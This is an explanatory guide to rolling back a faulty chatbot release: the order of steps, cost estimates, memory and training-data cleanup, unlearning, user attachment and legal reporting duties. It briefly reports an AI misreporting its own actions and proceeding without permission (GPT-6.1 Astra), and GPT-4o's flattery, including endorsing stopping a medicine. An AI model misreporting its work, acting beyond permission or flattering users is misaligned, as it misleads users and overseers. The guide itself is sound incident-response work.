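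The developer also needs dated copies of the learned state, one from just before each release and one from each day since. They need a log of what users have deleted, because restoring an old copy would otherwise bring back memories that users had told the chatbot to forget.

A separate switch should stop the chatbot from learning. It has to block new memories and keep new conversations and ratings out of the training set. The chatbot must still be able to read its existing memories, and users must still be able to delete them.

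The developer also needs control over every connector, including those run through other companies. In October 2026 OpenAI began letting some American subscribers text their "dot", an always-on agent in ChatGPT, through iMessage or RCS. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, an outside provider, Linq, carries the texts, and the agent uses the same memory as in the app. With a design like this, a false memory saved in the app could appear in a text message, and closing the app would not necessarily stop the texts.

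The developer should rehearse the rollback before each release. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, Amazon explicitly checks that each deployment can go backward as well as forward, because engineers have trouble spotting subtle incompatibilities by reading code. The imaginary chatbot's developer could move a test copy from release 41 to 42, let it save some memories, then move it back and check whether it still works.

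### The order of the steps

1. Stop learning. This takes seconds, and most users will barely notice. Every hour of delay adds nearly 42,000 conversations that could leave something in the memory or the training data. The developer should also copy the learned state at this point, because they will need it to find out what the faulty release saved.
2. Close the public entry points. Their replies reach bystanders, and for the imaginary chatbot they make up only 5% of conversations.
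3. Apply a prompt patch wherever the chatbot is still running. A prompt patch is a quick change to the system prompt that reduces a harm before the full rollback is done. The developer should first try it on the saved examples through each connector, and give it its own release number, such as 42.1.
4. Restore the old release in stages. It should go to a small share of users at each entry point first, in case it cannot handle something that has changed since it last ran, and then to everyone, starting with the busiest entry point. The patch should disappear along with release 42, because an instruction meant to restrain a flattering model might make the old one cold.
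5. Run the same probes on every service, and check in the logs that release 41 produced each answer. Public replies should reopen only after passing. The probes should run in private test threads, so that the developer doesn't repeat Tay's accidental return.
6. Resume learning last. Until the developer has found the memories and ratings that came from release 42, the restored chatbot could learn the same fault again.

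The first three steps do not depend on one another, so different people can do them at the same time. If the harm is severe, the developer should shut the chatbot down instead of relying on a patch. Services may finish rolling back at different times, as Anthropic's did in September 2025, so the developer should not announce that the rollback is complete until the last service has passed its checks.

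### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI carried out the best-known rollback of a chatbot update in April 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's launch.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and better use of user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memories of a user made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that this was widespread.

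A small shift in weighting can change which reply scores higher. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. If the weights shift to 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

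The update did well in OpenAI's tests, which did not measure flattery, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The experts who tried the model by hand were not explicitly testing for flattery either, but some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
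|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reached everyone |
| Saturday and Sunday | Users posted examples of flattery while OpenAI watched early use |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI applied a prompt patch |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began the full rollback |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users had the old version back first, then paying subscribers |

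OpenAI's release note had described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. A Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

OpenAI patched the system prompt by replacing an instruction to "try to match the user’s vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee first suggested that the old prompt had caused the problem. Willison (2025), who had compared leaked copies of the two prompts, reported that OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the patch was a temporary workaround. The newsletter Interconnects (2025) noted that the update included new weights as well as a new prompt, so changing the prompt could not fully undo the update.

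OpenAI said the patch removed much of the harm but published no measurement of this. It said the rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported Tuesday's announcement that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying subscribers. OpenAI did not explain this order. By late Tuesday everyone had the older version, about four days after the update had reached all users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

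The restored version may also have been somewhat too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" caused this fault, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), but OpenAI withdrew only the latest one. A developer should therefore run the failing examples on the old release before calling it good, and go back further if it fails them too.

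OpenAI's account does not mention pausing memory or rating collection during those days. The update had also changed when ChatGPT saves memories, so some memories from that weekend may have remained after the rollback.

### What OpenAI has done about its promises

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, a bad personality and testers' doubts as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised broader tests and, in some cases, an "alpha" phase for volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

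In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block a launch. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These faults matter most when a model acts on a user's behalf, so the case does not show that OpenAI would also hold back an update for being too flattering.

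OpenAI has been less consistent about disclosing limitations. Its release note for a voice update in June 2025 warned of unexpected changes in tone and pitch, but its notes on GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March described only improvements. When OpenAI changed how GPT‑5 responds to people in distress, its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) came out 24 days after the update.

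On October 29, 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering replies. The company disclosed the same day that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all of OpenAI's six measures, though fewer than the August model. Infobae noted that OpenAI showed these error rates only in a chart.

The Luna update also lowered the score on OpenAI's mental-health test from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new score. If the old score was equally uncertain, chance would produce a gap this large less than 3% of the time. OpenAI disclosed the decline but still released the update, which was intended to fix flattery.

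### Better-documented rollbacks

In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. This suggests that monitoring can trigger a rollback without a public outcry, but OpenAI's note on the rollback is only one sentence long.

Anthropic's account of the problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 is much more detailed. It gives the wording of the faulty instruction, the dates of each change and the version numbers of the fixes, but not the number of people affected.

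Anthropic reverted the lower reasoning level after 34 days and the wordiness instruction after four, and fixed the memory bug in a new version after 15. To avoid reverting the reasoning level, it had first added notices telling users they could choose a higher one, but most kept the default, which suggests that explaining a bad default may not be enough to fix it. The company now plans waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

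### What each hour of delay costs

Suppose release 42 had gone live at all four entry points and raised the share of harmful conversations by one percentage point at each. The imaginary chatbot would then have 10,000 extra harmful conversations a day, or about 417 an hour. The table compares five responses over the first 24 hours. In the first four, the old release takes over all at once at the end of the listed time.

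| Response | Extra harmful conversations | Conversations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback finished after 24 hours, nothing before | 10,000 | 0 |
| Prompt patch after one hour halves the harm; rollback finished after 24 hours | 5,200 | 0 |
| The same, and public replies closed after one hour | 5,000 | 48,000 |
| Old release kept ready; rollback finished after 1 hour and 15 minutes | 520 | 0 |
| Everything stopped after one hour, for 23 hours | 417 | 958,000 |

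For the patch, the total is 417 conversations in the first hour plus about 208 in each of the next 23 hours. Closing public replies looks like a poor option here because the table counts only conversations, not bystanders.

Stopping everything prevents the most harm but is by far the most disruptive choice. Compared with the patch, it prevents about 5,750 more harmful conversations, including those that would happen on a normal day, but it also prevents about 953,000 more harmless ones, or 166 for each harmful one. Losing that many harmless conversations would be reasonable to prevent instructions for suicide, but not to prevent rude jokes.

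An outage can itself do harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If the same share of the imaginary chatbot's conversations did, the outage would cut off about 480 such conversations. The developer should therefore show helpline numbers on every service while the chatbot is down, including in the messenger, where users would otherwise get no explanation for why the account had stopped replying.

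Keeping the old release ready prevents almost as much harm as stopping the chatbot everywhere, and no conversations are lost. However, the developer has to pay for extra servers, and the old release helps only if someone switches to it. If the developer took 16 hours to respond, as xAI did with Grok in July 2025, about 6,700 extra harmful conversations would happen before even the fastest switch.

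If the developer has to roll back one entry point at a time, the order affects how many harmful conversations get through. If each rollback takes six hours and nobody applies a patch, starting with the app, then the messenger, groups and public replies, lets through about 4,400 extra harmful conversations, compared with about 8,100 in the reverse order. Public replies can wait until last because the developer has already closed them.

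### How a rollback can fail

The developer may forget to roll back one of the services. Suppose they restore release 41 everywhere except in the private messenger. The rate of harmful conversations for the whole chatbot falls from 1.1% to 0.4%, which looks like progress, but the messenger still has 3,000 extra harmful conversations a day. Old versions of the app on users' phones can cause the same problem if part of the fault is in the app itself, so the release record and the probes should cover these old versions too.

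The old release may also not be able to read new memories. Suppose release 42 has a million conversations a day, and 5% of them produce a memory, which it saves in a new format. After ten days, release 41 would be unable to read 500,000 memories. Some might contain a user's allergy or a request never to mention a dead relative. Switching back to a version that can't read the new data can cause errors or corrupt the data, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Manage Blue-Green Deployments on AWS ECS with Database Migrations*.

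Amazon avoids this by changing a data format in two phases. For the chatbot, the first release would read both formats but keep writing the old one. The next release would start writing the new format only after the first is running everywhere. The developer can then roll back one release without losing access to any data. For small changes, it is simpler to add new fields and leave the old ones unchanged, which works if the old software ignores fields it does not recognise. AWS's *Best Practices for Managing Data Synchronization and Schema Changes* recommends designing applications to tolerate such additions.

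An old release can lack recent safety fixes. If release 42 also closed a loophole that let users undress people in photographs, rolling back to release 41 reopens it. The developer can combine the old weights with the new classifiers, but nobody has tested that combination, so it needs its own release number and at least a short test at each entry point. The law may also have changed, and a release from before August 2026 might not include the label that EU rules now require.

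Some software saves replies to common questions to avoid running the model each time. After the rollback, it may keep sending replies that the faulty release generated. The developer should store the release number with each saved reply and delete the replies from release 42. Open conversations cause a similar problem because the old model receives the faulty model's earlier replies as input and may imitate them. Starting a new conversation would prevent this but would interrupt the user.

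Having too few servers can make a rollback very slow. Suppose the imaginary chatbot needs 100 servers at busy times and has 110, so the developer can convert only ten at a time. If each batch takes two hours to finish its conversations, load the old weights and pass a check, converting 100 servers takes 20 hours. With 20 spare servers, it would take ten hours. If the old release also needs 25% more computing per reply, 100 servers can handle only 80% of the traffic, and the developer would have to rent more servers or limit use.

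A rollback may leave some outside developers on the faulty version. Companies that sell access to a model often offer both a name that always points to the newest version and dated versions that don't change. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI offered GPT-4o as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and planned to add a dated version later. A rollback automatically reaches developers who use the "latest" name, but those who chose the dated version of a faulty release keep it.

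Changes to a company's own chatbot may not apply to customers who use its models through an API. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other old models from ChatGPT in August 2025, it kept them available through the API, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. The developer can warn customers about a mild fault and set a deadline, but if the harm is grave, it should redirect requests to the old release at once, even though this may break products that customers built around the new one.

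### When to repair forward instead

A forward repair, which fixes the current release instead of returning to an earlier one, is usually slower than a rollback. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft. Engineers ended 15.2% of them by rollback and only 7.6% by fixing code, because a code fix has to go through design, testing and release. They ended another 22.4% with improvised measures, such as blocking a user who was getting around a limit.

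Sometimes neither is necessary. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft and found that about 28% required a hotfix, an urgent repair to live software. Engineers ended many of the others by rerouting traffic or adding capacity. If only one group of servers is faulty, moving users to another group is faster than changing the release. But both studies mostly cover outages and slow or failed requests, so the shares could be quite different for harmful replies.

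The choice between repair and rollback depends partly on time. Suppose a rollback takes r hours, a repair takes f hours to diagnose, build and test, and the repair works with probability q. Trying the repair first, and rolling back if it fails, takes on average

f + (1 − q)r

hours. This is less than r when q is greater than f ÷ r. If a rollback takes 24 hours and a repair takes six, the repair is worth trying first if it has more than a 25% chance of working. If the old release is ready to take over in 15 minutes, a six-hour repair can never win. The formula assumes that harm continues at the same rate throughout and that a failed repair does no damage.

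Engineers can easily underestimate f. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the Claude Code bug that it fixed forward. Human and automated code reviews had missed the bug.

A forward repair is also better when going back would be dangerous or impossible. The old release may have a serious security hole, or the update may have changed stored data in a way the developer can't reverse. If several earlier releases have the same fault, there may be no good one to restore.

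Users' attachment to the current version also matters, especially if it has been live for months. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when the companion's personality changed. Some users could feel they are losing a friend if the chatbot returns to last year's personality, though few will be upset if it goes back only a week. The developer can sometimes avoid this by repairing only the harmful behaviour, and should tell users on every service what is changing and why.

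With enough staff, one team can begin the rollback while another works on the repair. The repaired version should then go through the normal tests as release 43, because releasing it untested would repeat the risk that made the rollback necessary.

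## Repairing what remains after a rollback

Restoring release 41 only changes how the chatbot replies from then on. Release 42's public posts stay up, its memories stay in storage, and its conversations are still queued for the next retraining. Some users have already acted on its advice.

Suppose the developer finishes the rollback at the end of May 8. With the start dates in the release record above, and if 5% of conversations again produce a memory, the developer has this much to check:

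| Entry point | Days on release 42 | Conversations | Memories saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 5 | 2,500,000 | 125,000 |
| Private messenger | 4 | 1,200,000 | 60,000 |
| Public replies | 3 | 150,000 | 7,500 |
| Group chats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3,850,000 | 192,500 |

### Tracing the records

Searching the logs for release 42 finds everything it wrote directly, but not what other releases learned from it. Suppose that on May 5, release 42 saves a note in the shared memory falsely stating that the night buses are free. On May 7, release 41 reads the note while responding in a group chat, repeats the claim there and saves a summary. The summary is labeled release 41 and comes from an entry point where release 42 never ran.

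To find such records, the developer needs to have logged which memories the model read in each conversation. The search then has four steps:

1. Mark everything that release 42 wrote.
2. Mark every conversation in which any release read a marked memory, or which continued after the rollback with release 42's replies still in it.
3. Mark everything the software saved from those conversations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they find nothing new.

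If some records lack a release number, the developer can use the date and entry point instead. Before changing anything, they should copy the marked records into a locked archive that neither the chatbot nor the training software can read, because engineers, regulators or a court may need them later.

### Posts, memories, training data and advice

Most of the 150,000 public replies are harmless, so deleting them all would be excessive. If 1.1% are harmful, as in the earlier example, that is 1,650 replies. The safety classifier described above would flag about 1,570 of them, along with about 1,480 harmless ones. Six reviewers, each reading 500 replies a day, could check all the flagged replies in just over a day. The classifier would miss about 80 harmful replies, so the developer should keep asking users to report them.

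The developer should simply delete a post that contains hate speech or a leaked secret. If a post makes a false claim, the developer should also post a correction in the same thread, because people who have already read the claim won't otherwise know that it was wrong. If other people have posted copies, the developer can only ask the service's owner or a search engine to remove them. Screenshots will survive, so a public page listing the false claims is also useful.

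Restoring the May 3 copy of the memories would remove all 192,500 new ones, including allergies that users mentioned for the first time that week. It is better to hide the marked memories and have release 41 write new ones from the users' messages, leaving out the chatbot's replies. The software should check the new memories against the log of deletions before saving them.

The queued training data is the easiest to repair. The 3.85 million conversations are about 13% of the 30 million collected between retrainings, so the developer can leave them all out, along with their ratings. The developer can also leave them out of the data for reward models and safety classifiers. If a training run has already used some of the marked conversations, the developer should restart it from a copy of the weights saved before it used any of them.

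Bad advice is the most urgent problem, because someone may already have stopped taking a medicine because of it. The developer should search first for replies about medicines, self-harm and money. If one in 1,000 of the 3.7 million private conversations concerned a medicine, 19 reviewers could read all 3,700 in a day. Each affected user should receive a message on the service where the advice appeared, explaining what was wrong and where to get help. The message preview should not mention the subject, because someone else may see the phone. The developer cannot contact bystanders who followed advice in a public reply, which is another reason to post corrections there.

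### Retraining from a clean copy or making the model forget

If release 42's conversations never reached a training run, restoring the old weights is enough. A fault that entered the weights several releases ago is harder to repair. If poisoned ratings went into release 39, releases 39 to 42 are all affected, and the developer has to return to release 38's weights and repeat four updates on cleaned data. If each update takes five days, the repair takes 20 days.

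Machine unlearning is a faster alternative. The developer trains the existing model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This can appear to work in tests and then fail when the developer quantizes the model, which companies often do to save memory and computing. Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, at most 16 in a 4-bit format.

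Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning because unlearning changes each weight so little. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), even a large training step changes each weight in a Llama model with 8 billion weights by around 0.000001, while the values in a common 4-bit format are about 0.00084 apart. If the weights lie at random between those values, only about one in 840 will round differently after the change. At full precision, billions of tiny changes together alter the model's answers, but rounding removes nearly all of these changes.

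*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) measured the effect on a benchmark where models have to forget news articles. At full precision, the models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles on average. After 4-bit compression, they had about 54%. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge returned in some settings.

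In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods for making a model forget content, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, but compression to 4 bits brought forgotten content back. No method combined thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to 4-bit compression.

Newer methods may do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, after 4-bit compression, its model's score for remembering news rose from 19.4 to 28.8, while its score for books fell from 30.9 to 25.5. These results are much more stable, although the news score still got worse. All these experiments used benchmark data, so they are only a rough guide to removing a false belief that a chatbot picked up from users' ratings.

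If the developer runs a compressed model for public replies and the full one in the app, a false fact that seems gone from the app could return in public. *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that the usual practice is to test only at full precision, immediately after training. The developer should instead test forgetting in every model format it uses, with reworded questions in several languages, and repeat the tests after the next retraining.

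Retraining from a clean copy is still the safer repair, but it works only if the developer has found all the bad data. Unlearning is more useful as a temporary measure during those 20 days, together with a classifier that blocks the false claim.

### Lee Luda

Private messages can end up in several parts of a chatbot, as happened with Lee Luda (also written Iruda). The South Korean company ScatterLab gave the chatbot the persona of a 20-year-old student and released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, but users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. ScatterLab withdrew it in January 2021.

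The country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) then investigated where the data had come from. ScatterLab ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which had collected users' conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company used these in three ways:

- It trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses.
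- It put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and Luda replied by choosing one of them.
- It posted models on the code-sharing site GitHub, together with 1,431 messages that revealed 22 first names and 34 locations.

Each use needs a different repair. ScatterLab could delete the reply database so that Luda could no longer send those women's words to strangers, but this would not change the trained model. Anyone could have copied the GitHub files during the 15 months they were public.

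The apps' terms had mentioned "New Service Development", but the PIPC ruled that this was not explicit consent to build a chatbot. In April 2021 it found eight violations. It imposed a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million won, and issued corrective orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The total of 103.3 million won was about $92,900, or 15 cents for each person whose messages went into the training data.

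ScatterLab said in January 2021 that it would destroy both the conversation database and the model trained on it, and it released a rebuilt Luda in 2022. Destroying the model avoided the uncertainty of trying to remove the data's influence from it. Regulators can also require a company to destroy a model. In January 2025 the PIPC ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy one it had built to score the risk of insufficient funds.

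### The harm that a reversal can do

Even a justified repair can hurt people who were attached to the chatbot as it was. The best-studied case is Replika, a companion app. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide, without warning. The chatbots began to answer advances with "let's change the subject". On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February 1 switch back.

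De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, with no such rise in the same weeks of 2022.

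De Freitas also led the Harvard research on personality updates that Boles reported in September 2026. It covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the change at Replika and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025.

| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about losing the chatbot that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
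| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Both studies cover the same Replika update, so they are not independent evidence. Negative posts rose by 11 points in the earlier study and 25 in the later one, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers select and classify posts. Both studies measured people's language, not their clinical condition, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users.

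GPT-4o's removal also affected people who used it for work. OpenAI removed it for most ChatGPT users on August 7, 2025, and restored it for paying subscribers within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

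Lai also found that the way OpenAI made the change affected the protest. Among 31 posts that described the change as "forced" or used similar words, 52% demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The group is small, but it suggests some of the anger was about having no choice.

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though at ChatGPT's scale that is probably still hundreds of thousands of people. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts up to the end of March 2026 and found that users not only mourned the old model but also disputed whether the newer ones were adequate replacements.

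These cases are a better guide to going back several months than to withdrawing a release after five days.

### Weighing it against the fault

Keeping a faulty release also harms people, though they may not be the same people a rollback harms. Replika's erotic side, which some users mourned, was driving others away. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes users who complained of sexual messages and pictures they had not asked for. Some had come to the app for help with their mental health.

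User protest is also a poor guide to whether a release is safe, since users may defend a release because it flatters them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

The severity of the fault should determine how much notice users get. OpenAI could give two weeks' notice because it was retiring an old model by choice. If release 42 caused 10,000 extra harmful conversations a day, two weeks' notice would allow 140,000 more. The developer should act at once on a grave fault and explain immediately afterwards, but it can wait a few days before acting on a mild one, such as too many jokes.

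### Softening the change

Offering the old version back helps only partly. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update and rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn their companion.

| Imagined update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Nothing changes | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to return to the version before the update reduced mourning when the companion had turned cold, but increased it when nothing had changed, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference. Developers should therefore not offer a way back from an update that users can't notice. They should never let users return to a release with a serious fault.

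False hope can also be harmful. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined about 800 Reddit posts about the end of relationships with AI companions. People who thought a change was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the companion, and one described being "addicted" to the cycle. People who ended the relationship themselves found it easier to move on. This fits the experiment if the option to go back is real. The developer should tell users plainly if the old personality is not coming back.

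The announcement should appear on every service at the same time. Users should keep their chat history and any safe memories, and be able to download them. A helpline number is sensible if many users rely on the chatbot for support. The developer should avoid making a show of the loss. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5.

Some users will try to recreate the old personality by giving the chatbot new instructions. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), based partly on 13 interviews and 43 survey responses, found that people already do this to protect a companion from model updates. A developer can help by offering settings for warmth and tone, as OpenAI did before it retired GPT-4o. The developer should first check that the warmest setting does not bring back the fault.

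### Who must be told, and when

There is no single law on faulty chatbots, so the developer's duties depend on what went wrong.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is 15 days in general, ten after a death, and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement, so the rule usually doesn't cover an ordinary social chatbot. It also has little effect yet. Article 73 falls under the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But a law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's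 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a limit of 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident. A developer that rents its model should tell the supplier about an incident quickly, because the supplier must report it.

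The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a company 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A chatbot causes a breach if it reveals a private memory in a public reply, but not if it is only rude. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026.

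Two California laws took effect on January 1, 2026. The companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report annually on crisis referrals. It sets no deadline for reporting a single incident. The frontier-model law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 targets catastrophic dangers, such as losing control of a model, so it doesn't cover most faults in a social chatbot.

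The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets no reporting deadline but affects who pays for harm. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A company also can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later if the cause was software or an update under its control. A developer would therefore probably remain liable for dangerous behaviour that its chatbot learned from users. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses, so the locked archive could matter in a lawsuit.

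Suppose that at 10 AM on Monday, December 14, 2026, the imaginary chatbot's developer confirms two faults. A connector has put the chatbot's memories about 40 European users' health into public replies. The chatbot also told a woman in Germany to stop taking a medicine, and she is now in hospital with serious complications. The developer trained the model itself, and the model counts as a systemic risk.

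| Who | Why | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 users | Their health information was public | As soon as possible, ideally that day |
| Data protection authority | Personal data breach | 10 AM on Thursday, December 17 |
| EU AI Office | Serious harm to health | December 29 |
| National authority under Article 73 | None, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system | None |
| California's emergency office | None, because neither fault is a critical safety incident | None |

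If the woman had already died when the developer learned of the case, the AI Office's deadline would be December 24. If the developer resolves the incident on December 18, the final report is due by February 16, 2027.

The developer should not wait for these deadlines to contact other users who received the same medical advice. It should also tell the service's owner that morning, who may be able to remove the 40 replies and other people's copies of them faster than the developer can.
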